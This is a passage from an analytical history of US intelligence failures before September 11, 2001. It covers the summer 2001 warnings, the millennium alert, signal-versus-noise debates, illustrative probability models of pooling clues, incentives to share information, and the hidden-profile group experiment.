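Tenet (2005) rejected most of this in *Response to Inspector General's 9/11 Accountability Final Draft Report*. He wrote that his head of intelligence collection, Charles Allen, had used the memorandum as leverage to make the agencies gather more on al Qaeda. He called it "nonsense" to suggest that agency heads did not know the priority merely because some could not recall receiving a piece of paper. He said the CTC had put a plan in place in 1999, which the inspector general had wrongly dismissed as tactical. He also quoted an August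 2001 report by the inspector general's own office that praised the CTC for coordinating intelligence across the agencies.

That quotation is embarrassing for the inspector general, whose office changed its mind about the CTC after the attacks. Tenet is probably also right that agency heads knew he cared about al Qaeda. The inspector general agreed that Allen's work was the most effective joint effort against bin Laden, though he dated its start to early 1998, months before the memorandum. But Allen's job was to get the agencies to collect more intelligence. Tenet names nobody in his reply whose job was to decide which agency would act on it. He also acknowledged that the 1999 plan ran through the CTC, whose chief and al Qaeda unit let the Malaysian case lapse within a year.

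### The summer of 2001

In the spring of 2001, reports of planned attacks rose to their highest level since the end of 1999, and they rose further in June and July. One report warned of something "very, very, very, very" big. Tenet told the 9/11 Commission that "the system was blinking red". A senior CTC official said that he and a colleague had considered resigning to warn the public.

Overseas, officials acted quickly. On June 21 the military command for the Middle East raised its alert in six countries to the highest level, and the Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain. The next day the CIA warned all its station chiefs of a possible suicide attack on an American target, and the State Department notified every embassy. The embassy in Yemen closed. The CIA and its foreign partners moved against al Qaeda cells in some 20 countries, and may have prevented attacks on two or three embassies.

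Inside the United States, officials mostly passed on warnings. On July 2 the FBI told federal agencies and local police that it had no information about a credible threat at home but could not rule one out. It asked them to "exercise extreme vigilance" but did not say how. A week later 37 officials from 27 agencies heard a briefing on the safety of federal buildings, and each was to decide whether their own agency needed to do more. On July 19 the FBI's acting director, Thomas Pickard, reminded the heads of his field offices to have evidence teams ready to move in case of an attack, but he did not ask them to look for a plot. The FAA held 27 special briefings for airlines between May and September, two of which dealt with hijackings, in both cases overseas.

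The Commission gave two reasons for the difference. What details the reports gave pointed abroad, so the foreign response made sense. The agencies that worked abroad had also dealt with such alerts before, and Roger Cressey, who worked for Clarke, said they had a "playbook". The domestic agencies had none, and nobody told them to write one. Foreign intelligence officers were watching for attacks overseas, and domestic agencies were waiting for signs of terrorists already settled in the United States. Nobody was looking for foreigners coming into the country to attack it.

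Senior officials each believed that somebody else was handling the domestic side. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, understood that the FBI had told its 56 field offices to watch suspected terrorists more closely and question informants. A White House staff document from the time mentions such an order, but the FBI found only an April 13 message requesting information on Sunni extremists, with no mention of a threat at home. Rice's deputy, Stephen Hadley, said the two of them did not see coordinating domestic agencies as their job. They left that to Clarke's Counterterrorism Security Group, a committee of officials from the main agencies, but Cressey said the group did not tell the agencies what to do. Attorney General John Ashcroft, who oversaw both the FBI and the INS, assumed that the FBI was doing what it needed to, and later conceded that this was a dangerous assumption.

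Pickard claimed that Ashcroft had told him he did not want to hear about the threats anymore. Ashcroft denied it, two other officials at the briefing supported him, and the Commission could not settle the matter. On either account, Ashcroft gave no instructions and Pickard did not ask for any, so the dispute matters less than the attention it received would suggest. The head of the FBI's Miami office told the Commission that he learned only after September 11 how serious the summer's warnings had been.

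Clarke saw it differently. In an e-mail to Rice four days after the attacks, he wrote that the domestic agencies, including the FAA, had known that his group expected a major al Qaeda attack, possibly in the United States. That is probably true of the officials who came to his meetings. But the INS official at the July 5 briefing never got the summary she had asked for, so an airport inspector had no way of knowing what she had heard.

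### Seventy investigations

President Bush had asked several times that year whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. CIA analysts responded with an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US" in his daily intelligence briefing on August 6. It was the thirty-sixth item on bin Laden or al Qaeda in his briefings that year and the first about an attack at home. Most of the article was history, but near the end the analysts wrote that the FBI was conducting about 70 "full field investigations" across the country that it considered related to bin Laden.

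Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he had found this heartening. A reader could easily take it to mean that the FBI was hunting for the people behind the summer's warnings. But the figure came from the FBI, and the Commission found that the CIA had simply repeated it, as other agencies habitually deferred to the FBI on domestic matters. "No one looked behind the curtain", it wrote. A check would have shown that the FBI had very few analysts on the bin Laden threat (its head of counterterrorism later wished for 500 "instead of two") and that most of its agents outside New York had heard nothing of the threat.

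The White House and the CIA sent the full briefing to only a handful of people, which also made a check unlikely. The FBI's director, the attorney general and Clarke, who were best placed to say what the figure of 70 investigations meant, instead received a shorter daily summary for senior officials. On August 7 that summary carried the same headline but left out the 70 investigations and the references to hijackings and to the surveillance of buildings in New York.

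Nobody called a meeting about the August 6 article in the President's Daily Brief. Tenet saw Bush on August 17 and at several briefings from August 31 onward, but remembered no discussion of a threat inside the country. Bush said that if his advisers had told him of a terrorist cell in the United States, they would have moved against it. On August 28, Jane's request that the New York office look for Mihdhar went out under the heading "Request to Open a Full Field Investigation". The President had heard about cases of this kind three weeks earlier, but the acting director of the FBI did not learn of this one until September 11.

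### The weeks before the millennium

The government had done much better twenty months earlier. On November 30, 1999, Jordanian intelligence overheard Abu Zubaydah telling an associate that "the time for training is over". The police arrested 16 people and found 71 drums of acids for making bombs. According to the 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat*, the most senior national security officials met on December 8 and told Clarke's group to plan how to disrupt further attacks. On December 14 a customs inspector in Washington state stopped Ahmed Ressam, who had explosives hidden in his rental car.

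Clarke's group then met every day, and President Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, said cabinet-level officials met constantly. Tenet spoke to 20 foreign counterparts. The FBI asked for more intelligence wiretaps than ever before. In the summer of 2001, by contrast, it was letting some lapse because the applications had errors. Local police departments and airport managers received threat information they had never seen before and would not see again before September 11.

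The change at the FBI was the most striking. Its officials normally said little at meetings, but during the alert they briefed in person, and Berger observed that they found it hard to hold back in front of cabinet-level officials. After the alert, they went back to saying little because, they said, anything from an open investigation might go before a grand jury, whose proceedings are secret. The law had not changed during those weeks, so it cannot by itself explain why they said so little before and after.

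The alert shows that the agencies could share information and work together, but it is weaker evidence that doing so stops attacks. Jordanian officers had uncovered the first plot before the alert began. The inspector who stopped Ressam credited her training and experience, and the Commission concluded that the national alert had apparently played no part. Al Qaeda itself tried to attack an American warship, USS The Sullivans, at Aden on January 3, 2000. The attempt, which nobody in the US government noticed, failed because the attackers had overloaded their boat with explosives and it sank.

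The CIA also lost Mihdhar and Hazmi in the second week of January, just after the agencies stood down from the alert. News of the Kuala Lumpur meeting had moved unusually well, reaching both Berger's staff and the FBI's director, but nobody was assigned to follow the men onward. The alert also produced a restriction on sharing the NSA's bin Laden reports that did harm later. The 9/11 Commission traces it to December 1999, about a year before the FISA court imposed its own conditions. Attorney General Janet Reno had approved surveillance of three Americans abroad on condition that criminal investigators not see the results without permission, and the NSA extended the condition to all its reports on bin Laden. The FBI soon stopped sharing information the way it had in December, but the NSA's restriction, somewhat loosened, remained in place and kept Jane from sharing what the reports said in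 New York.

### What a government could keep

The 9/11 Commission credited the alert to several conditions. The table sets them beside the summer of 2001.

| Condition in December 1999 | Summer 2001 | Could it last? |
|---|---|---|
| People were already anxious that computers would fail at the date change | Nothing comparable | No |
| Police had arrested plotters with links to the United States | Moussaoui was in custody from August 16, but nobody had tied him to al Qaeda | No, since it depends on catching someone |
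| The arrests led the television news | News stories looked back at finished trials | Partly, since officials can publicize an arrest but not keep it in the news |
| Cabinet-level officials gave the threat constant attention | They heard warnings often but did not direct the domestic agencies | Not for more than a few weeks |
| FBI officials reported in person to people who outranked them | Clarke's group met, but nobody above it pressed the FBI for details | Yes, if someone senior has the job of asking |
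| Local police and airports received threat information | Officials believed they could not send it to the field | Yes, by changing the rules on distribution |

A standing committee was not enough. Clarke chaired the same group in 1999 and 2001, with many of the same officials. In 1999 the group had a deadline, an instruction from the cabinet to make a plan, and arrested men whose American contacts the FBI could investigate. In 2001 it had more warnings but none of these three things. Of the three, a government can supply only the instruction whenever it chooses.

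The effect of publicity is harder to judge. The Commission thought that sharing information with the public mattered at least as much in 1999 as anxiety about Y2K computer failures, because the whole country had seen Ressam's face and people were watching for others like him. But officials in 1999 could show the public a suspect and his explosives. In July 2001 they could have said only that something terrible might happen somewhere, probably abroad. In August, though, the FBI could have announced Moussaoui's arrest.

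Clinton's advisers tried to make the lessons of the alert permanent. In 2000 they reviewed it and devoted much attention to border security, but they never got the leaders of the Justice and Transportation departments to support the changes, and little had improved when they left office.

The 9/11 Commission later described how a permanent national center, with staff from every agency, might handle a case very like Kuala Lumpur. In its example, the NSA learns that a suspected terrorist is traveling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. The center works out who he is and where he might go next. It then assigns the work abroad to the CIA, the entry points to border officers and the search at home to the FBI. The center plans and tracks this work but does not command it. It revises the plan as he moves and takes any agency's objection to the National Security Council. Somebody at the center would still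 have to decide which travelers deserved a plan, and Cofer Black remembered the Kuala Lumpur operation as one among many.

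## Noise and hindsight: how much could have been seen

To pick out the travelers who deserved a plan, officials would have had to distinguish them from everyone else who looked suspicious. After the attacks this seemed easy. By mid-2002 FBI director Robert Mueller had conceded that there were "dots that should have been connected to the extent possible" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment 2002). The phrase suggests that the pieces, once connected, would have shown what was coming. Historians of Pearl Harbor had argued over the same claim forty years earlier.

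### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence at the RAND Corporation, called the information that pointed to the Japanese attack of December 1941 "signals", and the mass of irrelevant and contradictory information around it "noise". American officials had intelligence that Pearl Harbor was a possible target, but according to History News Network's tribute *Roberta Wohlstetter*, they also had intelligence pointing to Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had made people less watchful, and planners had trouble believing that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. The 9/11 Commission quoted Wohlstetter's warning that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear", but beforehand it has conflicting meanings.

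Wohlstetter also described a failure of integration. In 1941 several agencies held parts of the evidence, bureaucracy and security rules kept some of it from being shared, and nobody at the center put it together. In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling thought the greater danger was "a poverty of expectations", meaning that officials focus on a few familiar threats and neglect likelier ones. Zegart writes in *Spying Blind* (2007) that the Pentagon classified the book in the 1950s and blocked its publication for five years, although its sources were all unclassified.

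Some intelligence reports from before September 11 now look like clear warnings. In August 1998, according to the 9/11 Commission, American intelligence received a report of Libyans who wanted to fly a plane into the World Trade Center. That September, a source who had walked into an American consulate in East Asia described a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into a US city. Nobody could corroborate either report. The first described the right building and weapon but the wrong people, and it came three years before the attacks. Richard Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among many, because the number of warnings about al Qaeda and other terrorists was "in the tens of thousands-probably hundreds of thousands."

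The threat reports of 2001 named many different places. In early May a walk-in to the FBI claimed there was a plot against London, Boston and New York. In mid-May an anonymous caller told a US embassy that bin Laden's supporters were planning an attack in the United States with high explosives. On May 24 alone, according to the 9/11 Commission, officials were dealing with alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and a possible cell in Canada. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, wondered that summer whether bin Laden was only studying how the Americans reacted. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, and the CIA thought the reporting was too sophisticated to be just a psychological operation.

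These reports were dramatic, and they were right that al Qaeda meant to attack, but the Commission could not say for certain that any of them concerned September 11. An analyst who connected all of them correctly might still have been no closer to finding Mohamed Atta.

### What pooling can do

An invented example shows how much difference pooling clues makes. Suppose one person in 100,000 is a plotter, and three agencies each hold one kind of clue. Each clue is 30 times as likely to turn up about a plotter as about anybody else. For example, it might fit 90 percent of plotters and 3 percent of innocent people.

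Under Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, each clue multiplies the odds by 30. The odds start at 1 to 99,999. They rise to 30 to 99,999 after one clue and 27,000 to 99,999 after three.

| Clues that fit the same person | Innocent people they would also fit, out of 100,000 | Chance that the person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99,999 | 0.001% |
| One | About 3,000 | 0.03% |
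| Two | About 90 | 0.9% |
| Three | About 3 | 21% |

An agency with one clue has a list of about 3,000 people, almost all of them harmless, and good reason to work on other things. If the three agencies compare their lists, about four names remain, which a few agents could look into within days. So each official can judge his own evidence sensibly while the government misses something it could have found. Even a person who fits all three clues is probably innocent, and a 21 percent chance that he is guilty justifies an investigation but not telling the president that an attack is coming.

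The calculation also assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that one does not make the others more likely. Real clues often go together. A foreign student at an Arizona flight school probably knows other foreign student pilots and may well pay with money from abroad, and this is as true of innocent students as of terrorists. If the second and third clues mostly repeat the first, and so each raise the odds only threefold, the chance after all three is about 0.3 percent. If they add nothing to the first, it stays at 0.03 percent.

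Threat reports can seem to confirm one another when they all come from the same rumor. On June 25, 2001, Clarke told Condoleezza Rice that six separate intelligence reports showed al Qaeda personnel warning of a coming attack. The reports were very strong evidence if six people knew of the plan from their own work on it, but they amounted to a single clue if all six had picked up one rumor in the Afghan camps. An analyst often cannot tell which, because agencies leave details about their sources out of the reports they share.

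*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies this kind of mathematics to Pearl Harbor and allows for signals that are "independent or correlated". The paper also treats the timing of a warning as a decision, since the analyst can alert her superiors at once or wait until she knows more. In a fast-moving plot, waiting for each extra clue leaves less time for anyone to act on it.

### Fifty million pairs

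The table applies only if somebody already knows that the three clues are about one person. Finding that out is usually most of the work. Analysts who compared each of 10,000 reports with every other would have to check about 50 million pairs (10,000 times 9,999, divided by two). Even if only one comparison in a million suggested a connection that isn't there, which would be an excellent error rate, they would still get about 50 false leads.

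The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of reports. At 100,000 reports, which is within Clarke's range, there are about 5 billion pairs and 5,000 false leads. If an analyst needs a day to check each lead, the 500 analysts the FBI's head of counterterrorism wished for would need two weeks, and the two he had would need about ten years. Pooling everything without adding people to check the results could have made matters worse.

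How often a match is false depends on what is being matched, though. Two records with the same passport number almost certainly concern the same person, while two reports that both mention extremists and airplanes are usually unrelated. Surname matches fall somewhere in between. The Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui case resembled each other only in theme, so a search for such resemblances would also have linked many unrelated reports. Finding Mihdhar and Hazmi required comparing names with visa files and arrival records, which produces few false matches.

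The CIA had also already singled out Mihdhar. Its officers had his passport details and had watched him meet al Qaeda suspects, so the starting chance of one in 100,000 did not apply to him. If an officer had put the chance that he was preparing an attack at only one in ten, one more clue as strong as those in the table would have raised it to 77 percent. Clarke's hundreds of thousands of warnings are therefore a poor defense for people who stopped looking for Mihdhar after they had found him, though they are a good one for people who missed the idea of a suicide hijacking.

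### Are such failures inevitable?

Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. The evidence before a surprise attack is ambiguous, he wrote, and in the best-known cases the leaders who received the intelligence made the worst mistakes more often than the people who collected or analyzed it. He also thought remedies bring their own problems. Analysts who report every doubtful sign, for example, will miss fewer attacks but raise so many false alarms that leaders stop listening.

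Betts repeated the point shortly after September 11, writing that "even the best intelligence systems will have big failures." The 9/11 Commission accepted a version of it, saying that no president could promise that such a catastrophe would not happen again (quoted in the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report*, 2026).

Zegart replied that American intelligence was nowhere near the best before 2001. She counted 340 recommendations about the intelligence agencies in a dozen major unclassified studies from the decade before the attacks. The government had successfully carried out 35 and done nothing about 268. Weeks before the attacks, an internal FBI review of counterterrorism gave failing grades to all 56 field offices. Her count does not show that any particular recommendation would have caught a hijacker, and she writes that nobody will know whether the attacks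 were preventable, but it is a good reason not to accept Betts's argument as an excuse.

Betts and Zegart can both be right, because he claims that some failures will always happen and her claim is about how many. With the same evidence, officials can reduce missed attacks only by accepting more false alarms, but better evidence reduces both. With one telephone call, a CIA officer could have checked Hazmi's name against State Department visa records and had a better idea of whether to worry.

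### Plots that failed

Critics of the "dots" story also question whether governments stop attacks by joining scattered reports. Erik Dahl, a political scientist and former naval intelligence officer, pointed out that most research on surprise attacks looks only at disasters. A researcher can always find a neglected warning before a disaster. Researchers also need to study attacks that were prevented to tell whether the warnings people acted on were any different.

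Dahl therefore compared Pearl Harbor with the battle of Midway, six months later. Before Pearl Harbor, American commanders had many general warnings of war with Japan. Before Midway, Navy codebreakers told Admiral Chester Nimitz where and roughly when the Japanese fleet would strike, and he trusted them enough to set a trap. Dahl also examined well over a hundred failed terrorist plots against American targets. The authorities had mostly stopped them with specific information, often from informants, undercover officers or members of the public. Analysts who pieced together fragments played a much smaller part. He concluded that prevention takes a precise warning and a leader willing to act on it, and that broad strategic warnings, even accurate ones, are seldom enough.

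On this view, the main problem in 2001 was that agencies lacked the right information. The Joint Inquiry's finding that nobody had information on the time, place or specific nature of the attacks fits this well. Dahl's evidence has a bias that he could not entirely remove. Many of the failed plots that become public were by amateurs who talked to an informant, while agencies may keep quiet about cases in which patient analysis caught someone more careful.

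Dahl's distinction between collecting information and connecting it is also less sharp than it looks. The FBI informant in San Diego who knew Hazmi and Mihdhar was the kind of source that stopped plots in Dahl's cases, but no agent there knew to ask about them. If a CIA cable had reached the field office, agents would have known where to collect. Integration seldom reveals a plot by itself, but it can show people whom to ask next, and I suspect much of its value lies there.

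Paul Pillar, a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, has argued that the 9/11 Commission understated the strategic warning the agencies had given and expected too much of reorganizing them. The Commission had cited his 2001 remark against redefining counterterrorism around "catastrophic" attacks as an example of the thinking of the time. Pillar was defending his own record, but he has a point. A national intelligence estimate in July 1995 predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable points. The Commission called the estimate's description of the terrorists an excellent summary of the emerging danger.

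If the agencies had given that much warning, leaders could have acted without knowing about any particular plot. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, argues that leaders might have prevented the attacks this way. In 1997 a commission under Vice President Al Gore recommended dozens of changes to aviation security, including a security review of every traveler before boarding. Four years later the government had put none of them into effect as intended.

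That argument avoids the problem of noise, since a strong cockpit door stops a hijacker whether or not anyone has identified him. But it depends on choosing the right defense, and the Gore Commission was mainly worried about bombs. Its report did not mention suicide hijackings. On the morning of September 11, the airlines' computer profiling system selected ten of the nineteen hijackers for extra scrutiny, including nine of the ten on the two American Airlines flights, according to the 9/11 Commission's notes. The system also selected some passengers at random, so the ten selections can't all be counted as detections. All ten men boarded anyway. The 9/11 Commission later wrote that a serious study of suicide hijacking could have suggested changes such as searching the passengers the system selected.

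### Would it have been prevented?

Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, has given several answers to whether the attacks could have been prevented. In December 2003 he told CBS News, "This was not something that had to happen" (*9/11 Chair*). The Commission's report the following July was more careful. According to The Washington Times (2004), it identified nine points at which the plot had been vulnerable but added that "we cannot know whether any single step or series of steps" would have defeated the hijackers. In March 2006 Kean told Frontline that if the agencies had shared information there would have been "at least a chance of preventing it" (*Thomas Kean*). By 2021 he was saying that most of the commissioners believed the attack "would have been prevented" if the FBI, the CIA and the other intelligence agencies had communicated.

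The House Intelligence Committee quotes the last of these remarks to explain what drove the Commission. The remark was made from memory seventeen years later and is considerably stronger than anything the commissioners signed.

The 9/11 Commission considered the simplest case, in which the CIA watchlists Mihdhar and Hazmi in January 2000 and border officers turn them away. The commissioners thought it unlikely that this alone would have prevented the attacks. Al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to get into the United States, and neither man was a pilot, so Khalid Sheikh Mohammed could have sent replacements. The government might have learned more by letting the two men in and following them. But the FBI would have had to be patient, and it might have lost them or been unable to run such an operation.

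Kean's claim is broader, because he imagines agencies that talked to each other throughout, rather than a single name on a list. That would have created more chances to catch the hijackers, but it would not have ensured that anyone recognized what they were hearing or took charge of the case. Tenet heard about Moussaoui and did not act on it, and it is not obvious that more talking would have changed that.

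Counting missed opportunities can also make prevention look more likely than it was. The Commission listed ten in its chapter on hindsight, and Zegart counts 11 for the CIA and 12 for the FBI. If each of the Commission's ten had an independent one-in-ten chance of stopping the attacks, the chance that at least one would have worked is 65 percent. But seven of the ten concern the same two men, and many of the same officials were involved. If the list amounts to about three separate chances, the figure falls to 27 percent. These numbers are invented too, but they show how treating ten modest, related opportunities as independent could make someone too confident that the attacks would have been stopped.

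The Commission's caution therefore seems better founded than Kean's later certainty, at least on whether officials would have worked out the plan. Given Clarke's estimate of the number of warnings, it is very hard to believe that sharing them all would have revealed a plan to hijack four airliners on a particular date. The government seems to have had a better chance of disrupting the plan without understanding it.

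The plotters worried about discovery. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed thought that Mihdhar had endangered the whole operation by leaving the United States in June 2000, because he would have to get back in. The Commission believed that simply detaining Mihdhar and Hazmi could have derailed the plan. The Independent's *The '20th hijacker' and another missed chance* notes evidence in the Commission's report that bin Laden might have called off the operation if he had heard about Moussaoui's arrest. The FBI could have announced the arrest without knowing what Moussaoui intended. Al Qaeda might only have postponed the attack, but that would have given the FBI more time to search Moussaoui's belongings and look for Mihdhar and Hazmi, who were living in the country under their own names.

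## Why organizations do not pool what they know

The government missed these chances partly because of weaknesses its own advisers had already pointed out. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The Performance of the Intelligence Community*, two expert panels complained in 1998 and 1999 that security rules kept the agencies from sharing enough information. One panel had examined the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests, and the other foreign missiles. Others had been saying similar things for most of the decade, so ignorance of the gaps cannot explain why they lasted.

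### Five hundred recommendations

The 340 recommendations that Zegart counted came from six bipartisan commissions, three think-tank reports and three government reviews. These twelve sources made 514 recommendations in all, some of them about other parts of the government. Of the 340, the government fully carried out 35, and some of those asked only for further study. It partly carried out 30 and did nothing on 268. Zegart could not establish how far it had acted on the other seven.

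Most of the 340 recommendations made before the attacks concerned four problems: staffing and information sharing (106), the agencies' failure to work as one body (94), setting priorities (56), and recruiting spies (31). The inquiries after the attacks raised the same four.

Six of the twelve studies recommended that intelligence officers spend time working in other agencies. In the late 1990s Tenet ordered that nobody could reach the senior ranks without such a posting. Every agency, including the CIA, ignored the order. The people they did send were often mediocre. One senior official told Zegart he had thought of advertising the postings with the words "only stupid people doing unimportant work need apply".

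### Why nobody fixed it

Zegart's explanation starts inside the agencies. Officials have little time to examine their options, and their routines become harder to change over time. Specialization also makes it hard for each part of an organization to see what the others are doing. In the summer of 2001, FBI agents in Phoenix, Minneapolis and New York each had some of the relevant information, but none of them knew about the other two cases. Former Attorney General Janet Reno told the 9/11 Commission that she had "lacked confidence" in the Bureau's ability to "know what it had".

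Private firms have these problems too, but a firm that cannot change eventually closes. Of the 5.5 million American businesses that the Census Bureau tracked in 1990, 31 percent no longer existed four years later. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 85 percent of a sample of government agencies from 1923 still existed fifty years later.

Politicians could force agencies to change, but Zegart argues that few have a reason to. Presidents do not win elections by improving the CIA's personnel system, and members of Congress gain few votes from such work. Members also prefer many separate agencies because each one gives some committee something to oversee. Officials in national security agencies have strong views on reform because their agencies' work overlaps and one agency usually gains authority at another's expense. Zegart writes that resisting central control is rational for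 each agency but disastrous for the system as a whole.

American government also gives opponents of a reform many chances to block it, because a bill must get through committees, both houses of Congress and the president. In 1947 the FBI, the State Department and the military services used these chances to deny the new CIA any strong power over other agencies, which left the DCI with the weakness that the studies of the 1990s deplored.

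### The case against her count

In a 2022 review of *Spying Blind*, Dahl still called Zegart's book the most comprehensive academic study of the failures that led to the attacks, but noted that not all experts accept organizations as the main cause. The book's sharpest criticism came in *Intelligent Design*, a 2008 review essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Zegart had written that the CIA missed all 11 of its opportunities to disrupt the plot, a "100 percent failure" rate. The essay pointed out that counting only missed opportunities always gives 100 percent. Zegart left out the opportunities that officers took, some of which created the ones they later missed. For example, the CIA could be blamed for not sharing what it knew about Mihdhar's visa only because it had photocopied his passport.

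The essay also objected that Zegart treated every unused recommendation as evidence of failure, as if none could have been misguided or mediocre. Her own catalog supports this objection, since nine of the twelve reports recommended more intelligence from spies and one recommended less, so the agencies could not have followed them all. Her figures also count the same advice once for each report that gave it, so a single refusal by Congress to strengthen the DCI could appear as many ignored recommendations. Zegart admits that some proposals look shortsighted, and says she avoided judging their quality so that hindsight would not influence her results.

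They also disagree about watchlisting. Zegart wrote that the CIA was not in the habit of watchlisting al Qaeda members. The essay called this an error, saying that officers had well-established procedures and often used them. There is some evidence for both views. Border inspectors had turned away suspected terrorists because of the list, so somebody was sending in names. But a CIA employee told congressional investigators that it was "not incumbent" even on the bin Laden unit to send them. The CIA had a procedure, but some officers who held the most important names did not think it applied to them.

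The essay's broadest claim is that the agencies were constantly changing, because ambitious managers make their careers by starting new things. Zegart accepts that they changed a great deal. Work on the Soviet Union fell from 58 percent of intelligence resources in 1980 to 13 percent in 1993, and direct spending on counterterrorism roughly quintupled during the 1990s. She replies that an agency has adapted only if it changes as fast as the threats it faces. That test is sensible, but applying it precisely requires saying how fast the agencies needed to change. *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?*, a critique of one of her earlier articles, also disputes her assumption that new threats require agencies to reorganize.

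These objections weaken Zegart's numbers more than they weaken her account of why officials resisted reform. Twelve studies could be wrong about the remedy, but it is less likely that all of them were wrong about there being a problem.

### What sharing costs the person who shares

The conflict between what is rational for an agency and what is good for the country also applies to a single officer with a single report. Let p be the chance that the report matters to someone elsewhere, b what the officer gains if it does, and c what it costs her to share it. She will share it when

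p·b > c.

Let B be what the public gains if the report matters. The public would want her to share it when

p·B > c.

The public usually benefits far more than an official does when she shares a report, so there are many reports that the public would want her to share but that she has no reason to share.

In this example, the figures are invented and dollars stand for everything the officer cares about. Her report has a one in 1,000 chance of mattering. Clearing and sending it would take an hour of dull work, which is worth $50 to her to avoid. If the report turns out to be important, she will get praise worth $1,000 to her, and the public will gain $1 million. Her expected gain is only $1, so she does not send it, even though the public's expected gain is $1,000. She would share only reports with more than a 5 percent chance of mattering, while the public would want every report above 0.005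 percent.

Fear widens this gap. Suppose she also sees a 2 percent chance that sharing will bring a reprimand, which would cost her $20,000. That adds $400 to her expected cost of sharing, so she will now share a report only if it has more than a 45 percent chance of mattering. "Jane", an FBI analyst, was in roughly this position in August 2001, when she kept a Cole investigator out of the search for Mihdhar. The FISA court's order had already made her colleagues afraid for their jobs.

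In 1999 the German government gave the CIA the first name "Marwan" and a telephone number in the United Arab Emirates. Marwan al Shehhi, who used that number, later flew United Airlines Flight 175 into the South Tower. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center (CTC) followed up the lead briefly, saw nothing to justify a special effort, and asked no other agency for help. To CTC analysts, the probability that the lead mattered must have looked tiny.

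Rewards are harder to design than the formula suggests. If the officer's employer rewards her only when a report proves important, the reward for a report with a one in 1,000 chance of proving important must be worth more than $50,000 to cover her $50. Paying her for each report would get her to share immediately, but then she would send everything, and other people would have to read it. If each reader's time costs $20, sending the report to 40 people costs $850 in all, less than the expected public gain of $1,000. Sending it to 60 costs $1,250, and the public would be better off if she kept it to herself.

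Sales (2009), in *Share and Share Alike*, argues that intelligence agencies see sharing as a threat to things they value, including their autonomy and their influence over senior policymakers. If an agency gives a rival its best material, the rival may use it to brief the president. According to SecurityInfoWatch, Roderick Kramer, who teaches organizational behavior at Stanford, found that the hoarding, turf wars and passing off of responsibility in the 9/11 Commission's account also occur in other large bureaucracies.

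### When sharing does harm

In *Intelligence Failures* (2005), the economist Luis Garicano and the federal judge Richard Posner used the economics of organizations to examine the September 11 attacks and the mistaken belief that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. They doubted that law enforcement and intelligence belong together in the FBI. An employer who wants two things from a worker but can measure only one will tend to get that one. The FBI could count arrests but not the attacks it prevented, so an agent who spent a year on intelligence gave up a year of visible results.

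They also warned about herding, in which people follow each other's conclusions instead of their own evidence. Suppose three analysts each have a 70 percent chance of being right. If they work separately and vote, the majority will be right about 78 percent of the time. If the second and third adopt the first one's conclusion, the majority will be right only 70 percent of the time, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Agencies can reduce this danger by sharing evidence before conclusions, but the rules protecting sources make evidence the hardest thing to share.

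This conflicts with the usual lesson of September 11. The agencies needed to share more about Mihdhar, but on Iraq they needed more people who had formed their own views. Posner argued that the 9/11 Commission, and then Congress in its 2004 reorganization, exaggerated the benefits of centralizing control over intelligence.

### Every boundary separates something

Reorganizing the agencies is the obvious alternative to changing what people gain by sharing. Hammond (2007), in *Why is the Intelligence Community So Difficult to Redesign?*, argued that any structure that joins some information separates other information. An agency that covered four regions and four subjects, such as terrorism and weapons, would have 16 piles of reports, one for each combination. Organizing the staff by region would put all the African reports in one office but scatter the terrorism reports over four offices.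 Organizing by subject would do the reverse.

The 16 piles make 120 pairs. Each arrangement keeps the two piles of 24 pairs in the same office and splits the other 96 pairs, and no pair stays together in both. Putting all 16 piles in one office would keep every pair together, but its staff would then have to read everything, which dividing the work was meant to avoid.

The CIA's Counterterrorist Center brought together terrorism reports from every region, but its reports on Khalid Sheikh Mohammed went to a separate branch for fugitives and did not reach the analysts who studied bin Laden.

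Some structures are still better than others under Hammond's argument, because some connections matter more. By 1999, the connection between al Qaeda members abroad and visitors to the United States mattered a great deal. A computer can also file the same report under two categories, but someone still has to look for the connection. "Robin", the FBI analyst who printed the Phoenix memo while working on the Moussaoui case, was looking for something else.

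### Hidden profiles

These explanations mostly assume that people have something to lose by sharing, or sit in different offices. Psychologists have also tested groups whose members sit together and want the same thing. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the best-known experiment, in which groups of four students were asked to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones. B and C each had four good and four bad, and all three had some neutral ones.

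Stasser and Titus let every member of some groups read everything, and in other groups they divided the information among the members. Each member of the divided groups read two of A's eight good points and all four of his bad ones, but all four of B's good points and only one of his bad ones. Each member therefore had reason to prefer B, although together they had all the evidence that A was better. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, and researchers now use it to test AI systems as well as people.

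When every member had read everything, 83 percent of groups chose A, compared with only about 18 percent across two versions of the hidden profile. Discussion mostly confirmed the members' first impressions, though it could have corrected them.

Probability explains part of this. Suppose each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact he knows. A fact that all four know will come up 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30 percent for a fact that only one knows. Facts that everyone knows therefore dominate the conversation. People also tend to argue for the choice they came in with, so a member who favors B has little reason to bring up A's good points.

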